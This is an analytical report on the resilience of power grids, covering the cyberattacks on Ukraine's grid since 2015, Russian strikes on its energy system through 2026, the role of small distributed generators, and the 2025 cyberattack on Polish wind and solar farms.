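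Defenders found the malware before it could act, which Slowik credits to their quick exchange of information. The chief information officer of DTEK, a large Ukrainian energy company, told The Record's *Life during wartime* that stronger defenses since 2015 and 2016 were the main reason Russian hackers had failed to shut down the country's energy system. A company officer has an interest in giving that explanation, but the April case is consistent with it. No breaker opened, so the attempt is little evidence of how well the grid itself would have coped. An outage affecting two million people would have strained repair crews far more than either earlier attack did.

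In October 2022, intruders cut off power by opening breakers at a Ukrainian substation while Russian missiles were striking energy sites across the country. The number of customers affected and the length of the outage are not public. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* describes wartime hacking as mostly inconsequential, but lists a "September 2022 power grid sabotage", apparently the same operation, among a handful of exceptions.

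The effect of the 2022 cyberattack is hard to isolate because it coincided with missile strikes. Opening breakers at one substation adds little to a shortage that explosions have already caused, but it can still do harm by occupying crews and leaving operators unsure which losses are physical. Manual recovery is also slower and more dangerous when crews have to shelter on the way to the substation, whereas the crews in 2015 worked well away from the fighting.

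### Proof of concept or a series of failures

In its retrospective, Dragos treats the 2015 attack as proof that an enemy can use a grid's own operating tools against it. E-ISAC and SANS add that the method was not inherently specific to Ukraine. Most of it relied on ordinary functions, such as remote access and the operators' own control screens. Each of the three companies used a different control system, and the intruders learned to operate all of them.

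Lovins and Lovins argued that variety makes an energy system harder to attack as a whole. In 2015 the variety among the three Ukrainian companies probably made the attack take longer to prepare, but their outages still began within half an hour of each other. This was a common-cause failure, because the intruders had found weaknesses that all three companies shared, including computers that the same erasing program could disable and substation devices that the same kind of corrupted software could ruin.

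Slowik draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events and argues that none of the attacks worked as planned. Manual switching cut the first one short, technical errors spoiled the second, and defenders caught the third before it began. The talk does not cover October 2022. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general reason. Hacking operations that aim for more speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. The grid attacks fit this pattern. The 2015 intruders kept close control, but they needed many months and caused a few hours of outages. The 2016 attackers aimed for a greater effect, and Slowik found signs that they had rushed their software development.

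A Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's work describes the 2015 and 2016 attacks as enormous effort for very limited impact. Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that such operations have limited usefulness. The sample is also small, and one more success on the scale planned for April 2022 would change the average impact considerably.

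Whether the attacks failed depends on what the attackers wanted. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, told Sobczak and Behr that the 2015 attack was a demonstration of power or a field test, and that an attacker who wanted to do harm would have picked other targets. Other observers saw revenge for blackouts in Russian-occupied Crimea. If the 2015 attack was meant as a warning, it succeeded, because it was noticed. The elaborate sabotage of the recovery is evidence against that interpretation, because a demonstration did not require it, although a test of tactics might have included it.

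Slowik's argument is stronger on the attacks' results than on the attackers' motives. Remote attackers have repeatedly opened breakers in Ukraine, and there is no good reason to doubt that they could do so elsewhere. But they have not kept a large area without power for long by hacking alone. This may be due as much to the condition of Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 as to any general weakness of cyberattacks.

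### What kept the blackouts short

Manual control mattered most in 2015. The control rooms could not monitor the grid and had lost their links to the substations, so power could return quickly only if someone drove out and operated the breakers on site. Without manual controls, customers would have had to wait for replacement devices or an improvised repair. The companies still lacked normal remote control two months later, though the wait might have been shorter in some places because engineers could have concentrated on the most important substations first.

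Hand switching was enough to restore power because the intruders ruined communication devices and hard drives but left the transformers, lines and breakers intact.

The crews could also reconnect districts to a live grid, because the attackers hit the distribution level and the high-voltage network above it kept running. That network could supply power at a steady frequency immediately, so nobody had to perform a black start, which means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside power. The same was true in 2016, when the attack reached the transmission level but hit only one substation.

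Attacker error explains much less of the 2015 result, because the tools did roughly what the attackers needed. In 2016, errors certainly reduced the number of devices affected and may have saved equipment. Such errors are also the least dependable protection, since attackers can correct them, as they seem to have done by April 2022.

Manual switching can restore power quickly after an attack on dozens of substations but be far too slow after an automated attack on hundreds. Suppose that restoring each of N substations takes a crew t hours, including the drive, and that C crews work in parallel. The total time is about N × t / C. Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations came back in about three hours, which ten crews could have achieved at one hour per visit. The same ten crews would need 30 hours for 300 substations. If the high-voltage network had also collapsed, they could not have finished even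 in that time, because many of the breakers would have had no live line supplying them.

### Islands and divided control

There is no record that islanding helped end any of these blackouts. The districts beyond the open breakers lost power, except for buildings with their own generators. Each of those buildings was technically a very small island, and Ukraine's hospitals had prepared to operate that way long before the first cyberattack on the grid.

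Larger islands would have kept some customers supplied in 2015, but they might have made reconnection harder. Because the districts had no power, crews could connect them to the main grid without matching frequency, voltage and phase. A district running on its own generators would have had to be synchronized first, and many distribution substations lack the equipment to do this. In an outage of three to six hours, the delay would have cancelled much of the benefit. The benefit would have far outweighed the delay if the 2016 attackers had destroyed transformers and left districts without a supply for months.

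An attacker can also do damage by forcing part of a grid to island. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' 2017 report on the malware, lists this as something the program might do, although it did not happen in Kyiv. An attacker could cut off a region while it is importing heavily, as South Australia was when its grid collapsed. A grid with well-chosen island boundaries and spare local generation would survive this better, but any remotely controlled switches at those boundaries would be among the first things an intruder would look for.

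After the 2015 attack, E-ISAC and SANS advised power companies to be able to run the larger system with operational islands that they can recover in reasonable time, if they cannot quickly replace the control devices they have lost. They offered this as one of several fallbacks, and the attack gives no evidence of how well it would work.

E-ISAC and SANS also propose dividing the control system while leaving the power grid whole. One proposal is to limit each operator's workstation to part of the territory. If a workstation can open breakers only in the eastern half, an intruder who captures it can black out only that half. Electricity still flows between the halves, so the company keeps the benefits of a large grid. This protection is incomplete, because an intruder may bypass the workstation and send commands directly, as the attackers at Kyivoblenergo did. E-ISAC and SANS therefore also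 suggest that field equipment accept commands only from authorized machines.

The study also adapts other ideas from grid operation to cyber defense. In a "cyber load shed", a company under attack disconnects every computer and network link that it does not need to keep the power on. In a "cyber blackstart", it rebuilds its control computers from clean copies that the intruders could not reach. Both would have been useful in 2015, when the Ukrainian companies had no quick way to tell which machines they could trust. Michael Assante, who co-wrote the study, raised the same worry about American utilities, telling E&E News that after an attack, malware may still be hiding in devices that appear to work.

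### Whether automated grids can still run by hand

Ukraine had inherited manual controls from the Soviet era, and its operators had recent practice with breakdowns. Utilities that automated earlier may have neither advantage. E&E News reported on a 2016 debate in the United States about how much of the old manual capability was worth keeping. Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, thought the industry could still run the grid manually because it had done so before. Marty Edwards, who led the government's response team for industrial control systems, was more cautious. He said a company with its staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one with equipment scattered over several states.

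Assante and two colleagues had argued in a 2015 paper for putting people and nonprogrammable controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. They recalled a worker named Fred who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefense a step backward, and preferred better software and faster fixes for its flaws. The two approaches compete for money and staff, but a manual switch still helps after an intrusion that better software failed to prevent.

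In an American study made after the Ukrainian attack, FERC and NERC asked eight power organizations how they would rebuild a collapsed grid without a working control system. All eight expected to manage it. Their black-start generators, the units that would start next, and the synchronization of islands did not depend on the control system.

All eight also expected the work to take longer, especially in the later stages, when more parts of the grid have to be coordinated. Operators would lose the software that estimates the state of the whole network and warns them which further failure it could not withstand. Staff would have to collect readings by voice and work out the state of the grid from them. A slow restoration can also outlast the batteries that run the equipment at a substation that has lost power. FERC and NERC recommended longer-lasting backup power at the most important substations,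 better backup communications, and food, shelter and transport for the crews. They also wanted utilities to practice restoration with the control system switched off.

These answers offer limited reassurance. The eight organizations were volunteers, and the study team had looked for competent ones that had already dealt with blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters. They described their plans and showed their documents, but the study did not test whether they could restore a dead grid by hand. The study examined the high-voltage system, while the 2015 attack struck local distribution companies.

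Manual operation was therefore still possible in the better-prepared parts of the American grid in 2017, but how much crews could do by hand is uncertain. A substation may have a working hand switch but no trained person within three hours' drive. To find out whether it could repeat what the Ukrainian crews did, a company would have to count its crews and vehicles, measure how long a visit takes, and compare the number of sites its crews could reach with the number one intruder could reach from a single control room.

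## Russian strikes since 2022 and what small generators saved

The hackers of 2015 and 2016 opened breakers that Ukrainian crews could close again within hours. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed grid equipment itself, and repairs can take months or years. Ukraine responded partly by installing small generators, batteries and boilers near the people who needed them. These kept many hospitals, water pumps and heating systems running, but they covered only a small part of the national shortage and could not replace Kyiv's largest heating plants.

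### Substations and the collapse of November 2022

Ukraine first lost a large amount of generating capacity in 2022, when Russian ground troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, with a capacity of about 6 gigawatts, and several coal-fired plants in the east. That October, after battlefield setbacks, Russia began mass missile and drone strikes on the grid. According to *Holding the Grid* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, Russia mainly targeted substations that winter, followed by power plants. By hitting many substations in several regions at once, Russia could cut users off from plants that still worked.

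On November 23, 2022, Russian strikes broke Ukraine's grid apart, and almost the whole country lost power. Losing the main substations can leave some regions with too much generation and others with too little. A similar imbalance blacked out South Australia in 2016. The IEA notes that Ukraine's Soviet-era grid was not designed to run for long in isolated parts.

A lack of power plants was probably not the main cause of the collapse. The IEA's October 2025 assessment, *Ukraine's energy security*, reports that the country's dispatchable capacity, meaning plants whose output operators can raise when needed, was roughly 38 gigawatts before the invasion, 19 after the first year of war and 12 after the spring of 2024. The grid therefore had far more capacity when it collapsed than in mid-2024, when operators had to ration power but kept the grid connected. More small generators in 2022 could have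 kept particular hospitals and pumps running that day, but they would not have reconnected the regions.

Spare capacity did more than dispersal to get Ukraine through the first winter. The country had inherited many more plants and lines than its wartime economy needed, and demand had dropped because factories had closed or been destroyed. Russia damaged about half of the country's large substations over 2022 and 2023, by the IEA's count, but crews could often route power around a damaged substation.

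Ukraine also tried to protect its existing substations. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights*, by Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues (2025), describes three levels of protection. The first uses sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stone) to stop flying debris. The second uses stronger structures around the equipment, which can withstand a direct hit by a drone or a near miss by a missile. Only the third, underground construction or a very heavy shelter, protects against a direct missile hit, but Ukraine has built little of it because it is slow and expensive. By the end of 2023 the grid operator, Ukrenergo, had the first two levels in place at its main substations. Its chairman said they had halved the effect of attacks. That is the operator's own estimate, but it suggests that hardening a few vital sites can compete with building new ones in scattered locations.

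### Power plants in 2024

In March 2024, Russia shifted its strikes to power plants, which take longer and cost more to restore than the grid. *Distributed is Harder to Hit*, a report for Greenpeace (Meres, 2026), describes the attack on the 1.8-gigawatt Trypilska plant near Kyiv on April 11, 2024. Russia fired eleven missiles. Air defense shot down seven before running out of ammunition, and the other four destroyed the turbine hall. Ukraine rebuilt part of the plant, but 19 drones badly damaged it again in September 2025.

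Between March and July 2024, Ukraine lost about 9.2 gigawatts of generating capacity. DiXi Group puts the year's total at around 10 gigawatts, counting both damaged and destroyed plants. By summer the shortage had reached 2.5 gigawatts and Kyiv had regular blackouts.

Kudrytskyi, then the head of Ukrenergo, argued that Ukraine should build many small plants without waiting for the war to end, so that Russia could no longer concentrate on ten or fifteen big ones (Euromaidan Press, 2024). His proposal became national policy.

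The next winter was easier than most people had feared. Ukraine restored about 3 gigawatts before it began, the weather was mild, and peak demand was 16.5 gigawatts, down from 18 the year before. Damaged plants can sometimes be brought back. Jermalavičius and colleagues mention a company that had restarted its thermal plants 41 times after shelling. But EUIdeas' *Surviving the winter* reports that damaged facilities rarely return to their original condition, and that outages after attacks have grown longer during the war.

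### Gas, and then everything at once

Early in 2025, Russia shifted its strikes to gas production and storage, cutting Ukraine's gas output by about 40 percent. DiXi Group suggests it did so because the power system had kept working despite the earlier strikes and gas stocks were low. Ukraine had repaired the damage by the end of the summer. Then, on October 3 and 4, Russia carried out its largest attack of the war on gas sites, which took almost 60 percent of production offline. Gas fuels the big cogeneration plants, the neighborhood boiler houses and most of the new small generators, so the strikes on gas sites threatened all three without hitting them directly.

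From October 2025, Russia struck gas sites, substations, power plants and city heating plants during the same cold months. In one attack that November, it launched more than 450 drones and 45 missiles, and most of the missiles got through, according to Meres. Russia has generally avoided hitting nuclear reactors, but it has attacked the substations that connect them to the grid. DiXi Group counted 12 mentions of output cuts at Ukraine's nuclear plants in International Atomic Energy Agency reports in 2025, up from 3 in 2024.

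DiXi Group's estimates of available capacity, in gigawatts, show what each campaign did. They leave out household solar panels.

| Date | Nuclear | Coal, gas and cogeneration | Hydro | Sum of these three | Wind, solar and other renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 6.6 | 37.5 | 9.6 |
| April 2023 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| May 2024 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
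| November 2024 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| May 2025 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| October 2025 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| January 2026 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The January sum agrees well with the IEA's figure for mid-January, when the system could supply about 11 gigawatts against a demand of 18. Before the winter, the energy ministry had expected 17.6 gigawatts to be available. Solar panels could do little to close the gap, because demand in January peaks when the sun is low or has set. Parts of the country, including Kyiv, went without power for at least 17 hours a day.

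Ukraine had less than 10 gigawatts of generating capacity left by the end of the winter, according to *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. Even with up to 2 gigawatts of imports from the European Union, it would be about 6 gigawatts short of a winter peak demand of 18 gigawatts.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 Russia resumed its attacks on substations, including those that carry power between regions. By November 21 Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Authorities in the Dnipropetrovsk, Kyiv, Sumy and Zhytomyr regions each reported more than 100 strikes.

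On November 3, Russia hit a substation that a nuclear plant depends on, in the year's biggest mass attack on the energy system (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*). Eight days later, it struck six major substations in four regions (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine*). Repeat strikes damaged equipment before crews had finished repairing it (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). By November 13, parts of the country had all-day blackouts (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*).

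The 1,000 strikes in the autumn work out at about 12 a day. The ministry counted 4,500 attacks in the whole of 2025, which is also about 12 a day. If it counted in the same way both times, the autumn average was no higher than the average for 2025, although single weeks were much worse. *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine’s energy grid in a single week* (Myrnyi, 2026) gives a figure equal to 18 a day. The autumn was probably so damaging because of the choice of targets and the condition of the grid by then.

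The return to substations also makes sense for an attacker with few large thermal plants left to hit. It is a problem for any plan based on small generators, because a gas engine in a town can survive a strike on the regional substation but cannot supply most of the town unless someone has prepared the local network to run as an island.

### Building the small generators

Ukraine's energy ministry counts gas-fired units, renewable plants connected to the local distribution network, and storage as distributed generation. Household solar systems of 5 to 30 kilowatts are the most numerous, according to the ministry's *Ukraine’s Energy Sector in 2025* (2026). The gas-fired units matter most on winter evenings because they can run in the dark and many also produce heat.

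Ukraine has added gas-fired units slowly compared with its losses. The ministry's regional figures for February 2026, which DiXi Group reproduces, add up to about 1.4 gigawatts. That is too little to include the country's solar panels, so it seems to cover mainly gas-fired equipment. Running at full output, all of these units would have covered a fifth of January's 7-gigawatt gap. By July 2026 Ukraine had about 1.8 gigawatts of gas-fired units. If the two totals count the same things, it added about 80 megawatts a month, and at that pace it would take more than seven years to fill a gap the size of January's.

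Small generators are more useful when they supply only critical loads, because a hospital or pumping station needs little power compared with the city around it. The IEA reports that a hospital in Zhytomyr uses solar panels and 30 kilowatt-hours of batteries to keep its intensive care unit and surgical department running for several hours during a blackout. Over six hours, the batteries would supply an average of 5 kilowatts. Solar systems now supply 83 hospitals under one European aid program, and in the Vinnytsia region a utility and a small hydropower company have set up five microgrids.

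In 2025 the energy company DTEK installed 200 megawatts of large batteries at six sites, with 400 megawatt-hours of storage in total. They help steady the grid's frequency and can power 600,000 homes for two hours. That much energy would cover a national shortage of 7 gigawatts for less than four minutes.

Many units arrived long before they produced any power. A few months after the government adopted its strategy for distributed generation in 2024, 83 cogeneration units had joined the grid and another 82 were waiting for installation. A March 2026 review of 137 donated units found that 41 percent, about 56, had not yet entered service. By August 2026, Kyiv had about 60 of the 200 megawatts of cogeneration it had planned.

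A donated engine needs a foundation, a gas supply, a grid connection and often a link to the heating network, and someone has to pay for each. The IEA's October 2025 assessment of energy equipment in general recommended that aid also cover delivery, installation and technical adaptation, which suggests that aid often did not. Customs rules and incompatible equipment also caused delays.

The IEA's *Policy Options to Accelerate Distributed Solar PV in Ukraine* reports that Ukrenergo still owed producers about 335 million euros for renewable electricity supplied between 2022 and 2025. When the government offered contracts for 11 megawatts of solar in a trial auction in December 2024, nobody bid. Households still kept buying panels to have power during blackouts, and since 2023 most new systems have come with batteries. Many owners never told the distribution company about their systems, so estimates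 of how much solar Ukraine added in 2024 range from 300 to 900 megawatts.

### What the 7 percent figure measures

According to the IEA's 2026 report, more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity has been damaged or destroyed, compared with 7 percent of its distributed capacity. The case for small generators often rests on this comparison. If size and dispersal explained the entire difference, small plants would be at least seven times safer than big ones.

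The 7 percent figure is hard to check. The IEA does not date it, define "distributed" or clearly identify a source. The same page of its report links to the October 2025 assessment, which argues that small plants are harder and costlier to attack but does not contain the figure. The total used to calculate the percentage is also uncertain because nobody has a complete count of Ukraine's household solar systems. "Damaged" is a loose category that can include a thermal plant that was running again within weeks.

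Other estimates of solar losses are somewhat higher. According to the IEA's solar report, Ukraine lost roughly 1 gigawatt out of more than 9, or about 11 percent, to damage, destruction or occupation. Large solar farms accounted for most of that loss, but most of the capacity was in distributed installations, which must therefore have lost less than 11 percent. Meres gives a loss of 14 percent for all solar power by 2024, against 86 percent for thermal and cogeneration plants. Greenpeace published the Meres report to argue against new large gas plants in Poland, but its table supports a big difference even if the exact numbers are off.

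#### Location

Much of the loss on both sides reflects where the front line ran, most clearly for wind farms. Meres reports that Ukraine lost 74 percent of its wind capacity, nearly as large a share as it lost of its thermal plants, even though a wind farm consists of many separate machines. The share was this high because most of the wind farms stood in the south and east. About 80 percent of wind capacity is in occupied territory, compared with 13 percent of solar capacity, according to UWEC Work Group's *Prospect for renewable energy in wartime*. The combined loss for wind and solar in Meres's table is 25 percent, so a definition of distributed generation that included wind farms would give a loss far above 7 percent.

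Occupation also raises the loss figure for centralized plants. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and three captured coal plants in the east had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. Subtracting that from the 38 gigawatts Ukraine had before the invasion leaves about 27, of which only 12 were available by the end of spring 2024, a loss of about 55 percent excluding captured plants. This estimate is rough because the captured plants may not all have been fully available before the war, but location alone does not seem to explain the large plants' losses.

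DiXi Group's estimates are stronger evidence that strikes mostly spared the smaller sources than the 7 percent comparison is. Russia made its largest captures of power plants in 2022, so the losses in these later estimates came mostly from strikes. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the available capacity of thermal and hydro plants fell from 8.6 gigawatts to 3.8, while renewable capacity rose from 7.1 to 7.5. New construction may hide some renewable losses, but the contrast is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

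#### Age

Many small generators are also new, so Russia has had less time to hit them. Suppose that every plant has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in each year of the war. After four years, about 34 percent of the old plants would be gone, but only 10 percent of those that had been running for one year. Age alone would make the new plants look more than three times safer. The IEA points out that new plants do have one real advantage, since they do not appear on old maps of the grid.

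#### The attacker's choice

Russia had good reason to aim at large plants first. It fired eleven missiles at Trypilska and removed 1.8 gigawatts of capacity, or about 160 megawatts per missile. To remove the same amount from 1-megawatt gas engines, Russia would have to find and destroy 1,800 of them. Lovins and Lovins saw the same protection in Japan's scattered hydroelectric plants.

That protection depends partly on the enemy having better targets. If a country had only small generators and no large plants like Trypilska, its enemy would attack the small generators, their fuel or the substations. The Ukrainian figures don't show what share of the small generators would survive such attacks.

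The other condition is that weapons are scarce compared with targets. The ministry counted 50,000 drones in the attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025. With that many drones, attacking 1,800 small targets is no longer impossible, though the attacker would still have to locate them and many of the drones would miss.

Russia appears to attack small sites when they matter enough. According to the IEA's October 2025 assessment, by the end of 2024 it had attacked more than 800 boiler houses, which are about as local as energy supply gets, along with 18 cogeneration plants and 354 kilometers of heating pipe. Russia had also begun to attack smaller power plants near the front, according to the assessment. Nobody has published what share of all boiler houses the 800 represent, so they cannot be compared with the 7 percent.

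Small generators in Ukraine appear to have suffered much less damage than large ones, partly because they are small and numerous. The exact ratio would probably not hold in another country or against another kind of attacker. Jermalavičius and colleagues expect small grids to supplement large ones rather than replace them.

### Kyiv and Kharkiv in the same winter

Repeated attacks in January 2026 left more than 5,500 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heat. Kharkiv is much closer to the front line, and its central heating systems had also failed, but it kept homes warm with heat pumps, cogeneration units and mobile boiler houses. The IEA presents this as evidence that decentralization works for heat as well as electricity.

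Kharkiv probably benefited from its small units, but the comparison with Kyiv is weak evidence of how much. The IEA does not report how many buildings in Kharkiv lost heat, how many small units the city had, or how many strikes each city suffered that month. One of the news reports it links to covers a government minister's complaint that Kyiv had been completely unprepared, but a national politician is not a neutral source on a city's preparations.

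Kharkiv also had more warning than Kyiv. In March 2024 Russia destroyed the Zmiivska power plant in the Kharkiv region, so officials there had almost two years to plan how to manage without large plants. Kyiv still relied on its own large plants when the winter campaign started. On October 10, 2025, Russia seriously damaged several of them and left 800,000 residents without power.

Kyiv's heating system also had 136 backup generators, 15 cogeneration units and 69 mobile boilers in place before the winter. DiXi Group judges that they kept the system broadly working. A boiler house gets its heat from gas but needs some electricity for its pumps, fans and controls, so when the grid fails, a modest diesel generator can restore heat to a whole neighborhood. This may be the best use of a small generator in the Ukrainian record, since each kilowatt of electricity makes many kilowatts of heat available.

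A backup generator can restart the pumps at a heating plant, but it cannot replace a wrecked boiler or turbine. Russia directly struck the three large cogeneration plants that account for 47 percent of Kyiv's heating capacity. The 69 mobile boilers could not make up for the loss of plants that heat large parts of a city of several million people. After Russia damaged the Darnytsia plant, many of the buildings connected to it had no other source of heat.

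Kyiv depended for electricity on its own plants and a ring of high-voltage substations around the city, and Russia attacked both. An attack on January 9 cut off more than 500,000 customers. DiXi Group estimates that the city's shortage in January and February equaled 35 to 45 percent of its available winter capacity.

### Why the backups fell short

#### Shared fuel

The small gas engines, mobile boilers and big cogeneration plants mostly burn the same fuel, delivered through the same network. A strike on gas production can therefore threaten hundreds of scattered units at once, a common-cause failure. In October 2025 Ukraine had about 13 billion cubic meters of gas in storage, close to its target, and could import more. Those reserves reduced the harm from strikes on production, but relying on them meant that the country's new decentralized supply depended on a small number of pipelines,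 compressors and storage sites, some of them above ground.

A city that wants its backup units to fail independently has to mix gas engines with diesel generators and solar panels, even though gas engines alone would be simpler to buy and maintain.

#### Cold

Backup generators are least reliable in cold weather, when they are most needed. DiXi Group reports that a standby generator's output can fall to 70 percent of its rating at minus 10 degrees Celsius, and that batteries can lose 30 to 50 percent of their charge in freezing temperatures. Diesel fuel can turn to gel in extreme cold. The figures come partly from companies that sell generators, so they are only a rough guide. If they are right, a clinic that needs 100 kilowatts at minus 10 degrees would need a generator rated at more than 140 kilowatts.

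Overuse also wore out the generators. Many of the small diesel units in Kyiv's food shops were built to run for 8 to 12 hours at a time, but owners ran them around the clock that winter.

#### Frozen pipes

If a building loses heat in severe frost and nobody drains the pipes in time, the water inside freezes and the pipes burst. Restoring power then does not help residents until the pipes are replaced, which may have to wait for warmer weather. DiXi Group found signs that this had happened in a number of Kyiv buildings by February 2026, though officials never confirmed how many.

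A few hours of backup power can save a building if a generator keeps the water circulating until a crew arrives to drain the pipes, even if the generator fails the next day. A generator that arrives a day late, after the pipes have frozen, cannot prevent the damage. The number of trained workers also limits how many buildings can be saved. If draining a building takes a crew two hours, 100 crews working without a break would need more than four days to drain 5,500 buildings, and at minus 15 degrees the pipes may not last that long. Small generators give crews more time, but they do not reduce the number of buildings to visit.

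Unserved energy does not measure this kind of damage. A ten-hour outage on a mild day may leave as many megawatt-hours undelivered as one in hard frost, but only the outage in frost can make a building uninhabitable until spring.

After the attack of January 20, all three Kyiv districts on the left bank of the Dnipro lost water, while the right bank lost only some pressure. Because the same attack affected both banks, DiXi Group attributes the difference to how the two halves of the city's network are built. A planner who knew about that weakness could have put generators on the left bank first.

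#### Strikes on one city

Spreading generators across a country gives limited help to a single city under concentrated attack. A gas engine in western Ukraine may be safe, but it cannot supply heat to an apartment in Kyiv, and it cannot supply electricity either once the substations between them are knocked out. In early 2026, the west had surplus generation while the east and south were short, and the damaged high-voltage network could carry only part of the surplus to them.

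DiXi Group therefore proposes that planners measure how much of its own demand each region could meet if it were cut off from the rest of the grid. The national total of 1.8 gigawatts is a poor guide to this because the units are unevenly spread. In February 2026, regions had between 1.5 and 145 megawatts installed. In Kyiv, the planned 200 megawatts of cogeneration would have been a useful reserve for pumps, hospitals and boiler houses, but the city had less than a third of it in August 2026, a few weeks before the next campaign began.

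## Cyberattacks on many small generators at once

Scattering generators forces an enemy to use more missiles, but it doesn't give the same protection against hackers. An intruder who has worked out how to enter one generator's control equipment can often enter every other generator with the same setup. On December 29, 2025, attackers did this at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. No customer lost power, because the farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid operators.

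### What distant generators have in common

A wind or solar farm usually has no staff on site. Its owner, its maintenance company and the grid operator all connect to it remotely, often through equipment similar to that at other farms. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes the Polish attack as the first major coordinated attack on distributed generation, and explains why small sites are easy to attack in large numbers. Owners build them on tight budgets that often leave little for security, and many sites are too small to fall under the rules for large power plants. Because sites use standard configurations, an attacker can reuse the same method at many of them.

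A maintenance company can be a shared weakness even if its customers use different equipment. If its technicians log in to every farm with the same password, an intruder who steals it can enter all of them.

Rooftop solar inverters often connect to a shared online service. The manufacturer, installer or service provider that runs it may be able to change settings or install new software on a very large number of inverters. An expert told PV Tech that these services are the main source of cybersecurity risk in solar power. Ten manufacturers ship at least 86 percent of the world's solar inverters, according to industry data cited in *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026). *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) points out that a botched software update could also disable many devices at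 once without an attack.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a region has 200 generators of 5 megawatts each, and an attack disables each one with a probability of 10 percent. The average loss is 100 megawatts. If the generators fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical attack departs from that average, is

5 × √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 21 megawatts.

Nearly every attack would then remove between 40 and 160 megawatts. The chance of losing 500 megawatts or more would be less than one in 10^45.

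Now suppose that 100 of the generators share a password, so that they all fail together with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise all survive. The other 100 still fail independently. The average loss is still 100 megawatts, but one attack in ten removes at least 500 megawatts, and the standard deviation rises to about 151 megawatts. A grid with 300 megawatts of reserve could cover the loss from practically any attack if all the generators failed independently, but with the shared password it would run short in one attack out of ten.

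Smaller generators do not solve this problem. If 2,000 generators of 0.5 megawatts replace the original 200, the standard deviation for independent failures drops to less than 7 megawatts, but it stays at about 150 megawatts if half of them share a password. The number of generators is therefore a poor measure of a region's safety unless planners also know which of them can fail together.

Variety among generators helps a grid that can withstand many moderate losses but not one very large one. Suppose the 100 linked generators belong to five groups of 20, with different equipment and passwords, and each group has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in an attack. The region now loses more than 300 megawatts in fewer than one attack in a hundred. However, at least one group fails in 41 percent of attacks, so losses of 100 megawatts become more common.

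The 10 percent figure is only an assumption. An intruder who has prepared for months may have a much better chance of success, and may attack all five groups on the same day, as intruders did in 2015 with three Ukrainian companies that used different equipment.

### Thirty Polish farms lose contact

The attack in Poland happened during snowstorms and freezing weather, shortly before New Year's Eve. The main technical account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team.

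Every affected farm used the same brand of remote-access device, which was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. The attackers erased most of the records, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some devices had contained known flaws for a long time. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to many farms.

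Once inside, the attackers disabled the controllers that connect the farms to the distribution companies, at least partly with automated tools. Many of the controllers still had their factory passwords. Some could check new software for the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had turned that check on. The attackers also locked staff out of communication equipment to slow repairs. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept running.

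In a few cases, the attackers did not have the password to an operator's computer and failed to guess it, so the computer was not damaged. These cases are the best evidence from Poland that variety can limit an attack, and setting a different password takes almost no effort.

CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to endanger generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, which relays findings from Dragos, puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 percent of Poland's output. Solar farms produce little in late December, so the power lost would probably have been lower.

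That judgment is reassuring about those farms on that day, but it is weaker evidence about an attack on three times as many farms in windy weather. It also depends on the farms being part of a large grid. The 30 sites averaged about 40 megawatts each, which Poland can easily spare. A town running as an island on one such farm would probably black out if it lost the farm, unless a battery or another generator took over at once. Splitting a grid into islands therefore makes each small generator more important to the people near it and a better target.

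It is also unclear whether the attackers tried to stop generation. According to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos could not tell whether they had tried to send operating commands or only wanted to disable communications. Dragos added that operating such equipment takes detailed knowledge of how each site is set up. Differences between the farms may therefore have protected generation even though their remote-access devices were alike, or the attackers may not have been trying to stop it.

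### Two heating plants

On the same day, the attackers tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys files, through the internal network of a large cogeneration plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The plant's security software blocked the attempt. ESET, which makes the software, found three versions of the wiper from that day, each apparently built after the previous one had failed. Intruders had been active in the plant's network months earlier and had stolen sensitive information and passwords.

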